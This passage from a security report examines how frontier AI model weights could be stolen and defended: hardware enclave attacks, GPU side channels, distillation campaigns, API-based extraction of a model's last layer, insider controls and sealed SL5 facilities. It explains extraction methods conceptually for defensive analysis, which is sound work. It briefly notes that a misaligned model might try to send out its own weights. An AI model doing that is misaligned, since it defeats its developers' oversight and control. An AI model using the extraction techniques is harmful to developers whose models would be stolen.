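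The second attack, in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), extracted the secret from which an AMD EPYC Milan processor derives its attestation keys. The researchers first ran their own code on the separate security processor that manages AMD's TEEs, then exploited weak access controls to read the secret. Someone with this secret can sign reports as if the chip had the latest firmware, so a later update doesn't make its attestations trustworthy again. A cautious developer would remove such a processor from its list of approved chips.

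For weights in a guarded building, these attacks are more worrying than the interposers, because an intruder who has taken over the host could attempt them remotely. But manufacturers can often fix the flaws behind them with new firmware, while they can't fix the memory encryption itself that way.

### Weaknesses in the accelerator

Jain and colleagues point out that the weights sit unencrypted in a GPU's memory even in confidential mode, so a flaw in the firmware that controls access to that memory could expose them. Many of the research designs that Wang and colleagues surveyed also lack memory encryption, so they can't defend against physical attacks on memory.

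Data-centre GPU systems have had firmware flaws. In early 2025, Nvidia warned that someone with administrator rights on a server's baseboard management controller could gain the same rights on the separate controller that manages a board of eight Hopper GPUs. Nvidia released a fix. In the warning, it listed information disclosure as a possible effect but did not report that anyone had taken weights from a GPU in confidential mode.

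Rowhammer is an attack in which a program reads certain memory cells so often that bits in neighbouring cells flip. In July 2025, University of Toronto researchers demonstrated a version called GPUHammer on an Nvidia A6000, a workstation GPU. A single flipped bit cut an image-recognition model's accuracy from about 80 percent to under 1 percent, which damages the model but doesn't steal it. The researchers found no flips on the A100, a data-centre chip with high-bandwidth memory, and Nvidia advised customers to turn on error correction. *GPUBreach* (2026) uses Rowhammer to gain higher privileges on a GPU, which is a more serious threat to weights because a program with enough privileges could read another program's memory.

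Sharing a chip creates other leaks. *PAGE404* (2026) examined Nvidia's GH200, which joins a CPU and a GPU and moves data between their memories automatically. A program in one isolated part of the GPU could identify, with 94 percent accuracy, which of ten workloads another customer was running. Two cooperating programs could also pass data between isolated parts at up to 15.5 kilobits per second, with errors in about 5 percent of the bits.

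The rate is high enough to steal a key but too low for most thefts of weights. Sending a terabyte through this channel would take about 16 years, even without error correction. The thief would also first need a program that could read the weights. A developer that doesn't share its accelerators with other customers avoids the problem.

Attackers can also measure a chip's electromagnetic emissions or power use. The BarraCUDA attack used emissions to recover weights from Nvidia's Jetson boards, small computers for devices such as robots and cameras. Another attack, TPUXtract, recovered the layout of models on Google's Edge TPU but not their weights. Both attacks needed equipment close to the chip, and the models were far smaller than frontier models. Attacks that measure a GPU's power use or timing have mostly revealed a model's architecture or size.

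A data-centre accelerator would be a much harder target for such measurements. It processes many requests at once, the signals from thousands of circuits overlap, and a frontier model has far more weights to recover. The small-device results therefore don't show that someone could extract a frontier model this way.

### Scrambling the weights in GPU memory

Jain and colleagues designed CloakLM for a thief who manages to copy a GPU's memory or record its PCIe traffic. It doesn't encrypt the weights but makes them harder to put back together, using only software:

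1. It fills the unused capacity of the PCIe link with meaningless traffic, which slows down anyone copying data over it.
2. It loads the model's layers in a random order.
3. It scatters each layer over 2-megabyte pages in random parts of the GPU's memory, and can reshuffle them later. The GPU's own address tables keep track of the pages, so the model runs normally.

They tested the third step with an earlier attack called TunnelS, which copies a GPU's memory through a modified driver. With ordinary software, they could rebuild up to 11 gigabytes of a Llama model from the copy in about eight hours. With CloakLM, they couldn't rebuild even 64 megabytes in that time, even though they assumed the thief knew the model's architecture and had a correct answer to test against. In their simulation of Hermes, loading the layers in random order reduced the stolen two-class network's accuracy from about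 90 percent to 50 percent, which is no better than guessing.

Jain and colleagues measured no slowdown in producing answers when CloakLM reshuffled the memory no more than once every 1,000 to 1,500 steps. Each shuffle takes about 1.5 seconds per GPU. The extra PCIe traffic added 9 seconds to the loading time of a model with 8 billion weights and 36 seconds for one with 30 billion. It also raised the time to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to over 8 minutes. At that rate, a thief copying from eight GPUs at once could still take a terabyte in about 21 minutes.

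These tests don't show how long CloakLM would delay a determined thief, who could spend months trying to put the stolen pages in order. Jain and colleagues' own attack tried different page orders until the model gave the right answer. Each page still contains about a million readable 16-bit weights, so a thief might do better by looking for statistical patterns that show which pages belong together. Jain and colleagues aimed to make rebuilding a model cost as much as training a new one, but a test limited to eight hours can't establish that.

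CloakLM also depends on the host's operating system, hypervisor and drivers being trustworthy. An intruder who controls them can read the address tables and put the pages back in order. CloakLM could be a useful extra layer against a probe or a neighbouring machine, but not against the intruder that most hardware controls are meant to stop.

### Does it matter that vendors exclude physical attacks?

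Intel and AMD don't dispute that the interposer attacks work, but they say physical attacks are outside the threat model for these products. Intel didn't plan to issue an official vulnerability number for WireTap or Battering RAM, and said it had described the limits of its memory encryption in 2021. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix for TEE.fail.

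AMD has been more willing to act when a fix was practical. In December 2025, it released firmware updates for a flaw that could let an attacker run code on its security processor, even though AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes that attack as physical and outside the threat model too. Customers may therefore get help with an excluded attack, but a developer can't count on it.

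The vendors' position is fairly reasonable for a developer's own guarded building. An outsider would have to get past guards and access controls, open a running server, fit the interposer and collect the results without anyone noticing. For TEE.fail and DDRop, they would also need control of the server's software. A developer can make this harder by giving physical access and software control to different people, requiring two people to be present whenever a server is opened, and inspecting memory modules before installation.

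Guards offer less protection against the developer's own staff. A technician who replaces faulty memory has a normal reason to open a server, and the attack takes minutes. In a rented data centre, that technician works for the cloud company. *Physical integrity* adds that a government could order a cloud company to cooperate and forbid it to tell the customer. Guarding the building also doesn't stop an attacker from using attestation keys extracted elsewhere, so the developer still needs a list of approved CPUs.

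The vendors' exclusion removes most of the protection when a model runs on a customer's premises. A bank or a government agency, for example, might want to run a model in its own building so that its data never leaves. A customer that wants to steal the weights already controls the operating system and can take the server apart with no guard to stop it. A list of approved CPUs doesn't help, because the customer has an approved one. The customer could extract the key to the weights and decrypt the file.

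Intel's and AMD's current TEEs are therefore not enough on their own to protect weights from a customer willing to open the machine. Removing the CPU from the trusted computing base would protect against the interposers described here, but the customer could still try to probe the accelerator. The developer would have to add a tamper-resistant enclosure or give the model only to customers it trusts. WireTap similarly advises blockchain networks to stop letting unknown parties join as trusted nodes just because their hardware passes attestation.

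## Can an attacker go around the gate without breaking it?

Even an unbreakable gate controls only the traffic that passes through it, and only by the rules its owners set. An attacker can look for weights stored or sent elsewhere, or exploit software and people that the rules already authorize. Someone who mainly wants the model's abilities may not need the weights.

### Other paths and other copies

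A gate on the PCIe link does not cover data that accelerators send each other over direct links such as NVLink. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* therefore requires accelerators to encrypt this traffic in hardware and to check each other's identity without relying on the host. An attacker who taps the cable then can't read the data. But any accelerator that passes the check can read what it receives, so the operator also has to control which accelerators join the group and what code they run.

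Network cards that read accelerator memory directly are a problem mainly if the gate is badly placed. If the card and the accelerator share a PCIe switch, packets between them would not pass through a gate on the host's side of the switch. A gate directly in front of the accelerator could reject those packets. Operators may not want to block these direct transfers, though, because they speed up work that spans several servers. In that case, the network behind the card has to be inside the protected area and subject to the same outbound cap.

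An attacker who takes over the baseboard management controller can alter a server's startup software, though attestation should reveal this. The SL5 standard also calls for accelerators that reject firmware without the manufacturer's signature, even if the attacker fully controls the host. These checks don't protect against flaws in correctly signed firmware, so the controller's separate network needs a cap too.

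Stealing an unprotected copy would usually be much easier than any of this. RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights links poorly protected copies to past data breaches at Uber and Heathrow Airport. A checkpoint from the last days of training may be nearly as good as the finished model. Guo and Tomlinson note that models in AI storage systems may also be deliberately shared with outside parties.

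The SL5 standard requires every system with direct access to the weights to be inside a Weight Enclave. Researchers can't write and run code interactively there, because all code must pass testing and get a signature first. A developer can also encrypt each copy and release the key only to approved machines. These measures don't protect any forgotten copies made before the rules took effect. The standard also creates some new copies, because large transfers between enclaves have to travel on encrypted drives, which someone could steal along with the key.

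### Composition attacks

An accelerator runs a model as a series of kernels, small programs that each do one job, such as multiplying two tables of numbers or copying a block of memory. The SL5 standard requires a signature on every kernel. But a signature shows only that the developer approved the kernel, not that every use of it is safe.

In the composition attack described earlier, the attacker uses one permitted operation to copy weights into an output buffer and another to send the buffer to the host. Ordinary multiplication can leak weights as well. A layer of a model multiplies a list of numbers *x* by a table of weights *W*:

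*y* = *Wx*

If the attacker can choose *x* and read *y*, they can set the first number in *x* to 1 and the rest to 0. The result *y* is then the first column of *W*. Repeating this for each position copies the whole table, so a table with 10,000 columns takes 10,000 multiplications, each of a kind the model performs all the time.

Checking every sequence of kernels quickly becomes impractical. With 200 permitted kernels, there are 8 million possible sequences of three, before counting the memory addresses each kernel could use.

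The standard suggests replacing them with a few fused kernels, which combine many operations into one program. A fused kernel could take in the user's tokens, run them through every layer and return only the next token. The host could no longer request a single multiplication or read the results between layers. With three fused kernels, reviewers would have only 27 sequences of three to check. They would still need to verify that none of the kernels, alone or together, could send out weights.

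According to the standard, this approach wouldn't need the chipmaker's cooperation but might make the software more complex. Having the accelerator's firmware check the order of operations instead would allow more ordinary software but would need the chipmaker's cooperation.

The standard doesn't explain how to verify a fused kernel. It lists the feasibility of both approaches as an open question for training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability research. Inference looks like the easiest case because the same calculation repeats and only tokens have to leave. Interpretability research looks the hardest because its purpose is to examine the intermediate results that a fused kernel would hide.

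### People with the authority to open the gate

A developer has to let some people sign new code, approve unusual transfers and manage keys. Any of these people, or an intruder using their credentials, might be able to release the weights without breaking the hardware.

The SL5 standard requires two people to approve sensitive operations on the weights. At least one must have custodian clearance, the highest of five staff levels. The developer can enforce two-person approval by splitting a key so that neither person can use it alone. Two people with custodian clearance must also be present whenever anyone is in the areas that house the protected network.

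A two-person rule works much better when only a few people can give approval. Suppose, for illustration, that each custodian independently has a 5 percent chance of working for the same attacker, and that any two can approve a release. The chance that at least two work for the attacker is about 26 percent with 20 custodians and about 2 percent with five. If one approval were enough, the attacker's chance with 20 custodians would be 64 percent.

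Requiring two approvals also doesn't help if both reviewers are deceived. An attacker could hide a harmful change in a large routine update, and tired reviewers might sign it. Keeping the trusted code small makes such a change easier to spot.

The standard calls for background checks modelled on those for US government clearances, repeated every 13 months for custodians. It acknowledges that private companies can't vet people as thoroughly as the threat requires and may need government help. RAND describes how a capable attacker could train its own agents and help them become strong candidates for sensitive jobs, which an ordinary background check might not reveal.

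The SL5 standard also counts the AI model itself as a possible insider, because a misaligned or compromised model might try to send out its own weights.

### Tampering before delivery

According to the SL5 standard, an attacker who alters a chip during manufacturing could install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection. The standard calls for chipmakers to guard against tampering from the design stage onwards, and for buyers to inspect critical components with methods such as X-rays. It also calls for buyers to test a sample of accelerators to confirm that they block the host's access to memory and reject unsigned firmware.

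A sample can easily miss a targeted attack. If someone had altered 10 of 10,000 accelerators, a random sample of 100 would contain none of them about 90 percent of the time. A backdoor that activates only on a secret signal could also pass the tests.

Using several suppliers limits the damage that one compromised supplier can do. The standard requires two encryption devices from different manufacturers, in series, on each connection between facilities. A developer could likewise use an outbound cap built by a different company from the one that made the accelerator, so that the cap would still limit how much data a backdoor in the accelerator could send out. Using two suppliers for the accelerators themselves would be harder, because few companies make chips fast enough for frontier models.

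Software is much easier to tamper with. AI developers depend on large amounts of open-source code, and RAND's experts rated attacks through it as feasible for attackers at every level, including amateurs. They thought compromising hardware suppliers would be much harder for the two weakest classes of attacker. Developers can audit outside code and lock the versions they use. Reproducible builds, described earlier, can expose a compromised build machine, but they don't help if the original source code is malicious, because every independent build will contain the same backdoor.

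### Distillation

Developers often train cheaper models on the answers of their own larger ones, but most forbid customers to do the same.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI had made a similar accusation earlier that month in a letter to a US congressional committee. OpenAI said Chinese companies were using "third-party routers" to get around its access restrictions, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

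Anthropic published much larger figures in September. The table combines the September figures, reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, with the February figures from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying*.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
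|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | – |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | – | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 in 20 days |

The periods differ, and Anthropic may have become better at detecting these campaigns, so the figures don't show exactly how fast distillation grew.

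On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models since at least late 2024, and said the Chinese government was likely aware of it (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). China's Ministry of Commerce called the claims "groundless and legally unsound". In June, after Anthropic accused Alibaba of distillation, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quoted a former head of a Chinese AI company's research institute, who argued that distillation is a common industry technique and that Anthropic wanted to hold back Chinese competitors. Computer Weekly pointed out that many people accuse American developers of training on other people's data without permission.

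Anthropic has a commercial interest in restrictions on its rivals, and its counts depend on its own judgement of who was behind the accounts. But some of the behaviour it described is hard to explain as ordinary use. For example, when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The published figures don't show how much the answers improved the Chinese models.

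An outbound cap would hardly slow distillation. If the average answer had 1,000 tokens, the 151 million exchanges linked to Alibaba would come to about 600 gigabytes over three months. An outbound link of less than 1 megabit per second could carry all of it, and a large public service needs far more bandwidth than that.

Developers instead have to detect suspicious accounts and limit what the answers reveal. In October, Anthropic claimed that new safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90 to 99 percent and the amount of the model's reasoning they could extract by a factor of 10 to 100, according to EconoTimes. These are the company's own early results. Anthropic said the safeguards could wrongly block fewer than 0.1 percent of requests, and that some customers had to update their software.

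Distillers can respond by spreading their requests more widely. According to MeriTalk, the US agencies said the Chinese companies were already using several model providers, cloud platforms and resellers to avoid detection. In Senate testimony, Toner (2026) noted that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use. Stricter identity checks would probably stop more distillers, but would also put off some legitimate customers.

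### Calculating weights from the answers

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used the API, the interface that lets customers' software use a model, to recover the embedding matrices mentioned earlier.

A model's last layer multiplies a list of *d* numbers by a table of weights to produce a score for every token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, while *d* is usually only a few thousand, so the lists of scores can vary in only *d* independent ways. An attacker who collects more than *d* full lists of scores can use standard linear algebra to find *d* and recover the table up to an unknown change of coordinates.

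The APIs did not return full lists of scores, but customers could raise the score of any token they chose and see the probabilities of the top few. The researchers could work out the remaining scores by repeating this for different tokens. Extracting the whole table for two of OpenAI's older, smaller models cost less than $20 in API fees. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder.

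The method doesn't recover the layers before the last one, because their calculations aren't a simple multiplication. In a model with a trillion weights, a last layer with 100,000 tokens and *d* = 10,000 would hold a billion weights, or 0.1 percent of the total, which isn't enough for an attacker to run the model. Still, returning exact scores reveals much more than returning only the chosen token, so a developer should return them only where customers need them.

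### Stealing the methods

A rival could also steal the developer's methods and use them to train its own model. RAND's 2026 report calls these methods "algorithmic insights" and counts among them model designs, training techniques and ways to run models more efficiently. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance.

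Stolen weights give a thief a working model immediately, while a stolen method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. But the method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. A cap on outbound data does not protect a method that someone can explain in a conversation.

The 20 experts RAND consulted were most worried about human sources. An employee might give away a method at a conference without realising it is secret, or take it to a new job. An AI coding assistant with access to all of a company's code may also reveal parts of it to staff who aren't allowed to see them. In 2025, researchers found a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat that let outsiders extract code from private repositories.

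RAND mainly recommends compartmentalisation, which means dividing the information so that few people know all of it. At the lower security levels, this can be an informal habit of sharing research only with the teams that need it. At the highest level, RAND's measures include a ban on remote work, travel restrictions and living quarters on site. The experts disagreed about whether such measures would be worth the lost productivity. Researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different teams, so a developer that followed these rules strictly might lose some of the lead it was trying to protect.

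Protecting weights still helps to protect methods, because someone who has the weights can infer some of the techniques behind them.

### The cheapest route for each attacker

If the gate works, attackers are likely to choose whichever other route is easiest for them. The table gives a rough judgement for RAND's attacker classes and for a rival company, which may not want to break in at all.

| Attacker | Probable cheapest route | Most useful defence |
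|---|---|---|
| OC1 and OC2: amateurs and lone professionals | A leaked password or a badly protected copy | Few copies, all encrypted |
| OC3: criminal groups | Stolen staff credentials or malicious open-source code | Two-person approval, code audits |
| OC3: insiders | Their own access | Two-person approval, no direct access to weights |
| Rival AI company | Distillation | Account checks, less revealing answers |
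| OC4: leading cyber powers | Recruiting staff or placing agents | Vetting, a small group of custodians |
| OC5: top-priority state operations | Several routes at once, including altered hardware | Independent suppliers, an outbound cap |

RAND's experts judged that even amateurs could feasibly exploit exposed passwords and configuration mistakes or trick employees, because these attacks depend more on the defender's errors than on the attacker's skill. By comparison, a previously unknown software flaw sells for between $10,000 and $2.5 million, according to RAND. The cheapest would use up an OC2 attacker's budget, and the most expensive would cost more than an OC3 group has. A developer that installs a hardware gate before cleaning up its old copies and passwords would therefore gain little against these attackers.

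Distillation is cheap for a company that already trains large models, but less useful to a criminal group without the chips for training. It also produces only an imitation, which may lack some of the original's abilities. A group that wants to run the original model without its safeguards still needs the weights.

A state with plenty of chips and engineers could build a competitive model by combining distillation with stolen methods, without breaking the gate. It would have more reason to steal the weights if it needed the model's exact abilities quickly or wanted to study the model for weaknesses.

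## What would hardware built only to protect weights look like?

A state that wants a model's weights has the resources to search for the weakest part of the machine that holds them, and an ordinary AI server has many parts. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, point out that even the most advanced trusted execution environments (TEEs) depend on dozens of components, and that compromising any one of them could expose the weights. As an illustration, if each of 40 components had an independent 1 percent chance of containing a flaw the attacker could use, the chance that at least one did would be about 33 percent. With five components, it would be about 5 percent.

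They therefore propose a "secure weight module", a device that only stores a model's weights and runs the model. Their paper is an agenda for AI security based on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society. The experts ranked the module eighth in importance and confidential computing fourth.

### Why a model is harder to seal than a key

Banks already protect their most important cryptographic keys with hardware security modules (HSMs), small sealed computers built only to store keys and use them on request, for example to check a PIN or sign a payment. An HSM has no command for reading out a key in usable form, and many HSMs erase their keys if someone opens the case. An intruder who takes over the bank's servers can misuse the HSM for as long as they have access, but can't steal the keys.

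A secure weight module would treat weights in the same way, but it would need far more computing power. Gekker and colleagues describe the circuits in existing HSMs as relatively simple, whereas the module would need effectively a full GPU inside its case. A current data-centre accelerator gives off around a kilowatt of heat, so the case would also need powerful cooling that doesn't create a way in for a probe. A terabyte of weights would fill several accelerators, so the designers would have to put them all in one case or encrypt the links between cases.

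A model's answers also reveal more about the model than an HSM's outputs reveal about its keys. An attacker learns practically nothing about a key from the signatures made with it, and decades of cryptographic research support this. Gekker and colleagues say that no comparable research exists for AI models. Every answer contains some information about the model, which is why distillation works.

A bank that suspects a theft can also cancel the key and issue a new one, but a developer can't cancel stolen weights, so a single failure would do more lasting damage.

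### Inside a secure weight module

The module would have no operating system, hypervisor or drivers. Its memory would have two separate areas. One would store the weights and could be written only once, so an intruder couldn't alter the model later. The other would hold prompts, intermediate results and answers. Fixed pathways would let the chip calculate with the weights but never copy them into the second area.

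The chip would have only the instructions needed to run a model, with no general-purpose commands that an attacker could use to copy the weights. Even without a copy command, an attacker who can choose the input to a single layer can work out that layer's weights by ordinary multiplication. The chip would therefore have to accept only normal inputs, such as tokens, and run them through the whole model before returning anything.

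Other features would protect against subtler attacks. Parts of the chip would use its internal connections in fixed time slots, so an attacker couldn't learn about the weights by measuring delays. The chip would check that memory addresses are genuine and that its program follows only permitted paths. A separate monitor would continuously check that the chip is performing valid operations, and raise a fault if it isn't.

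A hardened case with sensors would surround all of this, and the module would erase its secrets if someone tried to open or probe it. At the memory speed that Petrie and Aarne give for an H100, overwriting 125 gigabytes would take about 0.04 seconds. The module would need its own backup power, because a thief could cut the main power first and cool the memory chips to preserve their contents.

The case would also have to block side channels. The main US standard for cryptographic devices, FIPS 140-3, covers tamper resistance but was not written explicitly for state attackers, so Gekker and colleagues call for a stricter specification. Some of the necessary expertise may already exist in secret. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo notes that the US government has held back some of its anti-tamper technology in the past and proposes that it help companies build such technology into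 standard hardware.

The interface may be the hardest part to design. The module could return only the most likely tokens instead of probabilities for the whole vocabulary, withhold the model's reasoning, or add a small amount of random noise to its outputs. It could also look for patterns of requests that suggest someone is trying to copy the model. These measures would reduce what an attacker learns from each answer, but some would also make the answers less useful. Gekker and colleagues consider this problem unsolved for many uses of AI, and say the module can't deliver its full benefit until someone solves it.

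They suggest aiming for a slowdown of less than 10 percent, and expect speed to depend more on the accelerator's design than on the security features. They also expect the module's simplicity to make formal verification easier, which means proving mathematically that a design has a certain property, for example that no sequence of commands can send out the weights. A chip fast enough for a frontier model would still have billions of transistors, but many would be in copies of the same circuit, which should make verification less work.

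Memory capacity could be a serious obstacle. Gekker and colleagues describe the weight store as on-chip memory, but storing a terabyte that way would take more than 1,100 of the Graphcore chips described earlier. A practical module would probably need separate memory chips inside its case, and its designers would have to protect the connections to those chips.

The module would also protect only a finished model. Training changes the weights constantly, so it would have to happen on other machines. A thief could steal the weights from those machines or from the copy the developer uses to load the modules.

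Some of the authors have commercial interests in AI security. Gekker works for Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, which sells security testing and assessments to AI developers. Two other authors co-founded Irregular, work there and own shares in it. Another co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents. The authors disclose that several of the paper's recommendations could expand the market for these companies' products, but they don't include the secure weight module among their examples. RAND had independent reviewers check whether these interests had influenced the recommendations.

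### Weights fixed in silicon

An even more specialised chip could have the weights built into its circuits. Taalas, a Canadian start-up, designs such chips for individual models, mainly to make the models faster and cheaper to run. An intruder can't alter weights that are part of the wiring, and a server that uses these chips doesn't need a weights file on its disks.

Fixing weights in silicon has serious weaknesses as a protection against theft, though it protects much better against alteration. The developer has to give the weights to the chip's designers and manufacturer, so a thief could target their files. Each finished chip contains a permanent copy of its share of the model, which no tamper sensor can erase. A thief who stole a complete set of chips could run the model, and a well-equipped laboratory might recover the weights by taking the chips apart and photographing the layers.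 Every new version of the model would also need new chips.

### Sealing the whole data centre

A developer could secure the whole building instead of sealing each accelerator. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes data centres that only run finished models and are meant to withstand the most advanced state attackers.

RAND proposes dividing the data centre into strictly separated parts and using data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction. It also proposes formally verifying the protocols that pass data between the parts, so that an intruder who controls one part can't exploit a protocol flaw to reach the next. The designers would include only the features the data centre needs, at every level from the overall concept to the circuits. The software would not change, and few people could enter.

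*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), a conference talk from March, explains how to design such a building. Comer works at RAND, and the talk addresses the same problem, protecting an AI data centre from a state. Comer and Young started with the losses they wanted to prevent rather than a list of possible attacks. They then wrote down every step in operating a generic data centre, removed as many steps and features as they could, and defined rules for the rest. They repeated this several times and made the following choices. The last column gives the probable drawback of each.

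| Topic | Comer and Young's choice | Probable cost |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Intermittent service that tolerates delays | Users may have to wait for answers |
| Software and connections | Fixed software, no networking | No remote repairs or quick updates |
| Design | Custom and special-purpose | Higher design costs, less use for other work |
| Deliveries | Restricted physical inputs | Spare parts take longer to arrive |
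| Staff | As few people on site as possible | Broken machines stay out of service longer |

They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside". Controls meant to stop attackers from misusing a feature such as remote maintenance can fail, and a system built without the feature doesn't need them.

Sealing the data centre also reduces the dependence on new chips. An intruder who controls a host there might still read the weights but would have very few ways to get them out. One is the link that carries the model's answers, so that link would still need a cap on outbound data.

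RAND acknowledges that limited connections, fixed software and restricted access make these data centres unsuitable for most purposes. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. An intelligence agency that sends in documents and waits an hour for an analysis could probably use such a data centre, but a public chatbot could not run in one.

### Accelerators and rooms for Security Level 5

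The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft from March 2026, covers training and research as well as inference. Its main use case is a developer close to automating its own AI research. That developer would get more value from using the model internally than from selling access to it, so it might accept a level of isolation that would make a service sold to the public unworkable.

The standard combines a sealed building with more secure accelerators. As in the GuardAIn design described earlier, an accelerator must shut the host out of its memory while the data there is unencrypted. It must also have:

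- a secure component for storing keys, which the host can't read
- an identity key built in during manufacture, so that it can prove its identity without the host's help
- a signed record of how it started up, which the sender of any sensitive data can check first
- tamper protection for the computing cores and memory as well as the component that holds the keys

The last requirement goes well beyond current commercial products, whose makers exclude physical attacks. The standard lets each organisation choose its sensors and responses, but mentions erasing sensitive data as one option.

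The standard's building requirements borrow from ICD 705, the US intelligence community's rules for rooms where people handle its most sensitive secrets. All equipment on the protected network must be in "Red Zones", which have continuous walls, floors and ceilings. The standard bans windows unless safety rules require them. People enter through two interlocking doors that let only authorised staff pass, and motion sensors cover the inside. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the site stores its secrets.

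Other requirements address side channels. Shielding around each Red Zone keeps radio signals in, and separate power equipment stops an eavesdropper from using the electricity supply to learn what the computers are doing. Systems that process the protected weights also need shielded racks. The rules forbid wireless devices, cameras and microphones. When a cable carries traffic from a Weight Enclave (the isolated zone for systems with direct access to weights) out of the Red Zone, it needs a hardened, alarmed conduit even if the traffic is encrypted. Ordinary rules for secret facilities require this only for unencrypted traffic.

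The draft leaves several details open, including how strong the shielding must be and whether a Weight Enclave needs its own rack, room or building. It lets a company's own security chief certify the site, but leaves open whether this gives any real assurance compared with government approval. A company in a hurry to use its new data centre would have an incentive to be lenient in certifying it.

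### What strict isolation costs

These designs slow updates at every level. New firmware changes the measurements that a secure weight module reports, so the developer has to update the list of approved values without locking out working modules. In a data centre with fixed software, even an urgent security fix has to wait for a planned visit. Isolation partly makes up for the delay because fewer attackers can reach an unpatched flaw, but it doesn't help against an attacker who is already inside.

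Debugging is difficult because the information an engineer wants may contain weights. Engineers can normally copy the contents of memory after a crash and examine them on another computer. A secure weight module would have to limit engineers to something like signed error reports, or a few measurements that reveal nothing about the weights. Gekker and colleagues mention a similar difficulty with existing TEEs, where companies aren't sure how to investigate a break-in without looking inside the protected area. Strong protection against theft could therefore make it harder to detect a breach.

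Bringing data in also takes longer under the SL5 standard. Outside data could contain hidden instructions or examples meant to sabotage the model, so it must first go through automatic screening in a separate area. People then review anything suspicious, or a sample of it. According to the standard, the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

The standard's outbound cap may make training across several sites impossible. The draft also leaves open whether any long-distance connection would be safe from a state attacker, even with several encryption devices in a row. If none is, a developer would have to fit each training run into one building or invent methods that need far less communication.

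A developer also depends on chipmakers, because it can't add tamper protection or an identity key to a chip after manufacture. One that uses several kinds of accelerator has to persuade several companies to build these in. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a newsletter post by elsiejang1, notes that by late 2025 Anthropic was using chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, each with a different security design. A thief could target the chip with the weakest design. A developer could keep its best model on one secure type of chip, but it would lose some computing capacity and bargaining power with suppliers.

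The cost depends mainly on scale. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. He doubts that companies would pay for them without outside funding, because a company bears only part of the harm from a theft and would fall behind competitors that spent less on security. He proposes government-owned facilities run in partnership with companies, like the US Department of Energy's national laboratories.

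### How soon could anyone build it?

The published estimates vary because they refer to very different things:

| Goal | Estimated time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Protection against criminal groups and insiders (SL3) | 6 to 12 months | RAND, August 2026 |
| Inference-only data centre for SL5 | Possible "today", after detailed design and prototyping | RAND, August 2026 |
| Tamper resistance against states | 18 months to 4 years | "Leading firms", cited by Gekker and colleagues |
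| Readiness for SL5, including training | By 2028 or 2029 | SL5 standard |
| Complete secure weight module | Several years | Gekker and colleagues |

The SL3 estimate, from RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), covers 262 controls that a company can introduce in stages. But SL5 needs buildings and chips that take years to plan. The task force behind the SL5 standard wants developers to start on these now, so that they could switch to SL5 within six months if they decided they needed it. The task force chose its target date partly with automated AI research in mind, which OpenAI expected by 2028.

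RAND's claim that an inference-only data centre is possible today is a considerable change. When RAND (2024) published its security levels, it said protection against the most capable states would include measures that "aren't yet feasible". A year later, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) still warned that such protection could take many years. Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, said in his later essay that no existing facility or security plan could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against such states.

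These statements can be reconciled because RAND's data centre doesn't allow "full use". It doesn't train models, its software doesn't change and its users may have to wait. Nevo recommended starting with small pilot sites that only run models. In an emergency, these sites could also hold a model that turned out to be dangerous after training, though the developer would have to find and delete every other copy. RAND's optimism is plausible for a small site like this, since data diodes, shielded rooms and formal verification all exist. But RAND also says that the detailed design and prototyping have yet to be done. The data centre's ability to resist an attack by a state will remain a prediction until someone builds one and lets skilled attackers try to break in.

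The agreement among these proposals is also weaker evidence than it might seem, because many of the same people worked on them. Nevo co-wrote *AI Security Priorities* as well, and the SL5 standard acknowledges contributions from three of that paper's other authors. Official US guidance is more cautious in scope. The July 2026 draft by Guo and Tomlinson analyses threats and gaps and gives only basic recommendations.

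The task force's target for training looks much harder to meet. The task force itself lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. Petrie and Aarne estimate that if a manufacturer started work on chips with a built-in gate in late 2026, those chips would replace older ones in frontier development between 2030 and 2034. A developer could start earlier with fewer new chips, but a frontier training run needs a great many in one place. By 2029, a government might therefore have a few highly secure sites for running models, while developers still trained those models on less secure machines.

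## Which of these controls are in use today?

Several companies now sell confidential computing as a way to protect weights, and Google offers its closed Gemini models on servers in customers' own buildings. It is harder to tell how much AI developers use hardware controls on the servers that hold their best models. They describe their security mostly in general terms, and outsiders have no agreed method for checking it.

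### What developers say about their own servers

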